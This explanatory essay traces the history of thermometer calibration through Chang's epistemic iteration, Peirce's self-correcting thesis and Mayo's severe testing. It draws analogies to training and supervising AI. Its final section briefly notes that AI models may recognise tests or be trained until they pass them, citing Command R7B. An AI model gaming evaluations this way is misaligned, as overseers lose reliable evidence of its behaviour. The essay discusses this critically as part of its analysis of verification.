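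But De Luc had assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by one degree, and nobody could test that without a thermometer. Theory didn't settle the matter either, because John Dalton's theory of heat implied the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied they were colder. Both men thought heat was a material substance, an idea physicists later gave up.

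### From touch to numbers

People first judged temperature by touch, which can tell ice from boiling water but can also give contradictory results. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second.

The thermoscope, a tube of fluid without numbers, shows only which of two things is hotter. People trusted it at first because it usually agreed with touch, and then used it to correct touch. For example, it gives a single reading in lukewarm water, which feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, adds that it shows caves to be warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder in summer.

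Scientists can come to trust an instrument over the standard that justified it. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard must agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but it need not agree everywhere. Where touch and thermoscope conflicted, scientists preferred the thermoscope because it was more consistent. A bad choice of fluid could have misled them. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, so a water thermoscope ranks things near freezing in the wrong order.

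To add numbers to a thermoscope, makers needed benchmarks, which are events or places whose temperature is always the same. (They called these fixed points, which are unrelated to the fixed points of a training loop.) Early candidates included the greatest summer heat, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermoscope can reveal a bad benchmark even without numbers, for instance by showing that one summer's hottest day was hotter than another's.

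For a century, thermometer makers had trouble using boiling water as a benchmark. Its temperature depends on air pressure, which they could standardise, but it also varied by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. De Luc suspected that dissolved air was causing bubbles too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The purified water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal one. In 1869, Georg Krebs reported liquid water at 200 °C.

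The researchers made these discoveries with thermometers calibrated against boiling water. Water usually boiled at a steady enough temperature to give them a usable scale, and with that scale they could detect variations in the boiling temperature. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that even when the water was above 105 °C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C.

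Steam turned out to be a good benchmark partly by luck. Around 1880, John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. Ordinary air contains plenty of dust, and earlier experimenters hadn't thought to filter it. If they had, their benchmark would have varied for no reason they could see.

### Regnault's test

Two benchmarks don't determine a thermometer's readings between or beyond them. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress on those readings without a theory of heat. He required only that all thermometers of one type give the same reading in the same circumstances, a requirement he called comparability. The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in one situation.

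Mercury thermometers failed the test because two made with different glass read 354.0 °C and 360.5 °C when an air thermometer showed 350 °C. Regnault also filled two thermometers with air at different densities, and these passed, with readings that never differed by more than 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. He had just discredited the mercury thermometer, but he could still use one here because the tubes held little air and never got very hot, so its errors hardly affected the result.

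Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer but can't prove one right, since all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way. The test could also have failed to single out one type, and Chang considers what would have happened if none had passed, or if several had passed and disagreed with one another.

### Beyond the range of the old instrument

In Siberia, some time between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin saw his mercury thermometer fall to −120 °F (about −84 °C). He trusted the reading because he thought a thermometer, unlike the senses, couldn't be deceived. But the mercury had frozen, which made the reading meaningless, and nothing about the thermometer showed that it was outside its working range.

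Joseph Adam Braun saw mercury freeze in St Petersburg in 1759–60. About twenty years later, Thomas Hutchins put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The outer mercury froze first, so the thermometer could still measure its temperature, about −40 °C. This corrected Gmelin, but it depended on the assumption that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point.

Claude Pouillet tested that assumption in 1837 with instruments that depend on other physical effects. One was a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He checked that it agreed with an air thermometer in a very cold paste of dry ice and sulphuric acid. He then used the thermocouple to measure mercury's freezing point as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. For the result to be badly wrong, thermometers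 based on expanding air, expanding alcohol and electric current would all have had to be off by similar amounts.

A similar extension went wrong at the other end of the scale. In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. His conversion put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977 °F, whereas modern values are between 2,100 and 2,190 °F. He had linked the scales as carefully as he could, but nobody knew whether silver and clay kept changing at the same rate.

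Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the rivals' main strength was that they agreed with one another. They agreed only roughly, with figures for cast iron that differed by well over a thousand degrees but were all below 3,500 °F.

Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, describes the general risk that a new method may match the old one wherever both work, but develop a systematic error where the old one can't be used. As a partial check, Jalloh proposes the rule from physics that both sides of an equation must be the same kind of quantity, so a mass can equal only another mass. This can expose a method that measures the wrong kind of quantity, but a method that measures the right kind may still give the wrong value.

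### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one to serve the goals of inquiry better, and what people learn can lead them to correct the standard they started from.

One of Chang's examples works like a training loop. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the mixture. The vessel would have no effect if it started at the mixture's temperature, which is what he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the experiment.

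Suppose that the liquids are at 20° and 80° and that the mixture would settle at 44° on its own. Suppose also that the vessel's starting temperature counts for a tenth of the result. If the vessel starts at 50°, the mixture comes out at 44.6°, and the next two rounds give 44.06° and 44.006°. In the straight-line map, λ is 0.1 and δ is zero. The loop approaches the truth because a vessel at the mixture's temperature leaves the mixture unchanged. But if the thermometer reads 2° too high, the readings will settle at 46°, and more rounds won't reveal the mistake.

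Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. Enrichment keeps the existing system and refines it, as when makers added numbers to the thermoscope. In self-correction, inquiry that relies on the system leads to changes in its content, as when scientists came to trust thermoscopes over touch. Chang compares self-correction to looking at his scratched glasses while wearing them, since he can see the scratches only because the lenses are still clear enough to see through.

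The reasoning is still circular, since theories of heat and thermometers support each other. Chang therefore offers coherentism, which relies on such mutual support, as an account of how knowledge improves, and doesn't claim that it shows the knowledge to be justified. Scientists have to start somewhere, so they can adopt a system they suspect is flawed and then work on the flaws.

Chang counts as progress any gain in a quality that people generally recognise as a virtue in knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity or explanatory power. He thinks truth can't serve as the measure of progress, though it may be the ultimate aim of science, because nobody can compare a reading with the true temperature. By his standard, air thermometers were an advance on mercury ones whether or not air expands exactly in proportion to temperature.

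This standard gives less guidance when the virtues conflict, as they do when self-rewarding training makes a model more consistent but less accurate on some questions.

Iteration can also get stuck. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang gives alchemy as an example of a dead end that forces people to start again from somewhere else. Psychiatrists had asked him about a different danger, that their categories of illness might become stable without being the best ones. He replied that stability has some value even then, and that there may be several good ways to classify illnesses.

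Thompson (2023), in *Path-Dependence in Measurement*, is more worried about such cases. Existing questionnaires on racial discrimination focus on treatment by individuals more than by institutions, and Thompson argues that they prevent the development of questionnaires that would be better for some purposes. For example, if a new questionnaire has to agree closely with the old ones, it will be marked down for measuring anything they leave out. Deferring to an earlier standard can then preserve its faults, so Thompson wants researchers to evaluate the first refinement of a concept instead of taking it for granted.

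### Does scientific method correct itself?

Chang doesn't promise that iteration leads to the truth, but the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) came closer to doing so. He accepted that a conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but held that "the further application of the same method must correct the error". For Peirce, this justified induction, which is reasoning from samples and experiments to general claims. Philosophers call this his self-correcting thesis, and even sympathetic ones have criticised it severely.

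The thesis is most plausible for sampling. Suppose a fifth of a city's trains run late, and the city estimates that share from a random sample. With a sample of 100 trains, the estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.4.

Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, argues that Peirce trivialized an older, bolder idea. The idea has two parts, that scientific methods will eventually expose a false theory and that they will also provide one closer to the truth. Laudan says Peirce claimed this for science in general but defended it only for estimates such as how many trains run late. Counting more trains improves that estimate but doesn't explain why they are late. Laudan also considers a weaker version of the second part, in which science can tell whether a proposed alternative is better but has no method for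 finding one.

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach based his defence of induction on the same simple case. He accepted that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. But suppose people always estimate the long-run frequency to be the frequency they have observed so far. If there is a long-run frequency, their estimates will eventually get as close to it as they like. If there isn't one, no method could find it, so they lose nothing by using this rule.

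His argument doesn't establish how long they will have to wait, and it supports countless other rules equally well. One such rule adds 1,000/*n* to the observed frequency after *n* trains, up to a maximum of 100%. It approaches the same limit, but its estimate of the share of trains that are late is 100% after 1,000 trains and still about 10 points too high after 10,000.

The sampling argument also doesn't cover systematic error. If the station clock runs two minutes fast, more observations will bring the estimate closer to the wrong figure. Peirce's partial answer was to take samples in different ways. Different methods are likely to go wrong differently, so if their results nearly agree, they are probably close to the truth.

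*(Part 3) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005) explains that Peirce also considered how much a biased sample matters. Suppose half the trains in a sample are late, and late trains may have been anywhere from half to twice as likely to be picked as punctual ones. Apart from chance variation, the true share of late trains is then between 33% and 67%. If 98% of the sample are late, the same possible bias puts the true share between 96% and 99%. So a bias weakens the conclusion but doesn't always ruin it, provided that people know how large the bias could be.

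Mayo thinks the critics misread Peirce, because he understood induction as testing. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the results fit it, and if the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Roxanne's daily look at her gauge isn't a severe test, because a broken gauge would pass too. On Mayo's reading, a method corrects itself to the extent that it includes severe tests. For instance, if a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, three independent runs will all give false alarms only once in 8,000 attempts on average, so repeating the test soon exposes a fluke.

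Peirce thought that accepting a claim merely because nothing has contradicted it so far was too weak a kind of induction for science, although people can't avoid it in daily life. Mayo remarks that this kind of induction may correct itself, "but with a bang".

Mayo's version is weaker than the claim that science always corrects itself, but easier to defend. People have to think of an error before they can design a test for it. No one noticed Gmelin's frozen mercury, for example, until others tested for it. A failed test also doesn't show what to believe instead.

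### Fact or convention?

Even a stable loop may have settled on a convention. Once everybody uses air thermometers, the readings agree, but scientists may merely have decided what "temperature" means. Chang and Bas van Fraassen both deny that people can compare a measurement with reality independently of their theories and instruments. Isaac accepts their account of the loops but argues that successful measurement still gives knowledge of the world.

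Isaac's argument relies partly on convergence, meaning that methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. In the early twentieth century, physicists used several methods to measure Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). Jean Perrin used the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using drops of oil, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. His method didn't rely on the jiggling, which could at most disturb his measurements. Others used the light from hot bodies or the blue of the sky. All these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, but none assumed a value for the constant, so Isaac counts their agreement as evidence about that value.

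He also relies on precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements agree. People can redraw a category to fit an awkward case, as with Pluto and the planets, but they can't change the distances between numbers, which mathematics fixes in advance. If water boils at 101.2 °C in one vessel and 100.0 °C in another, the gap is 1.2 degrees, and researchers can close it only by finding conditions in which the readings are stable. By 2014, they had measured Avogadro's constant to at least nine significant figures, up from two or three in the earliest work.

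Isaac calls his view fixed point realism. His fixed points are stable features of the world, such as the freezing point of oxygen. Measurement reveals the distances between them. This knowledge is limited because it doesn't include what temperature is. A new theory of heat could replace the present one without changing those distances.

The argument is strongest where precision and convergence occur together. Precision alone shows that something is stable, but not what, and in a training loop the stable thing may be the verifier's bias. The boiling point was a milder case. The 100 °C that everyone measured was real, but it was the boiling point of water with air in it, in vessels that weren't too smooth or clean. Convergence helps only if the methods could have disagreed, so Pouillet's thermocouple was better evidence than another mercury thermometer would have been.

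### Where thermometry differs from supervising AI

Coordinated Universal Time, the standard for the world's clocks, is a weighted average of many atomic clocks. A clock gets more weight if it has agreed well with earlier averages. If all the clocks slowed down together, their agreement wouldn't reveal it. But metrologists also compare the clocks with caesium atoms, whose behaviour defines the second and doesn't depend on the average.

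A group of language models that vote on one another's answers, with more weight for those that usually agree with the rest, is like a set of clocks that are averaged but never checked against a caesium standard. The temperature at which mercury froze did not depend on what Gmelin believed, and Regnault's thermometers could disagree even if he wanted them to match. A training loop has this kind of independent check only where it gets outside evidence.

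Thermometers also don't adapt to being tested. Mayo considers scales that give correct readings for known weights. There is good reason to trust them with an unknown weight, because to be wrong they would have to behave differently depending on what the person using them knows. Peirce admitted that a devil who interfered with his samples could defeat this kind of reasoning, but thought it enough that no such devil was at work.

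Passing a test doesn't guarantee that an AI model is reliable, because the model may recognise the test, or training may change the model until it passes, as happened with Command R7B. Thermometer makers also adjusted their instruments to pass tests, by marking the freezing and boiling points on them, but a glass tube has few features to adjust. A network has billions of weights and can pass the same checks in many ways.

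Researchers in thermometry also had a great deal of control. *Pluralizing measurement*, a study of how scientists determined the shape of the Earth, argues that the severity of such circles depends on how well scientists can predict and experiment. De Luc could remove the air from water, Gay-Lussac could change the vessel, and a mistake lost them little besides time. More than a century passed between De Luc's experiments and Aitken's discovery about dust.

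Scientists also changed their methods as they went. Chang points out that epistemic iteration, unlike mathematical iteration, has no fixed rule to apply at every step, and he admits that he is vague about how scientists find the next step. A training loop usually repeats one procedure. If that procedure stops correcting errors, someone has to notice and replace it, as Regnault did when he stopped trusting mercury at high temperatures.
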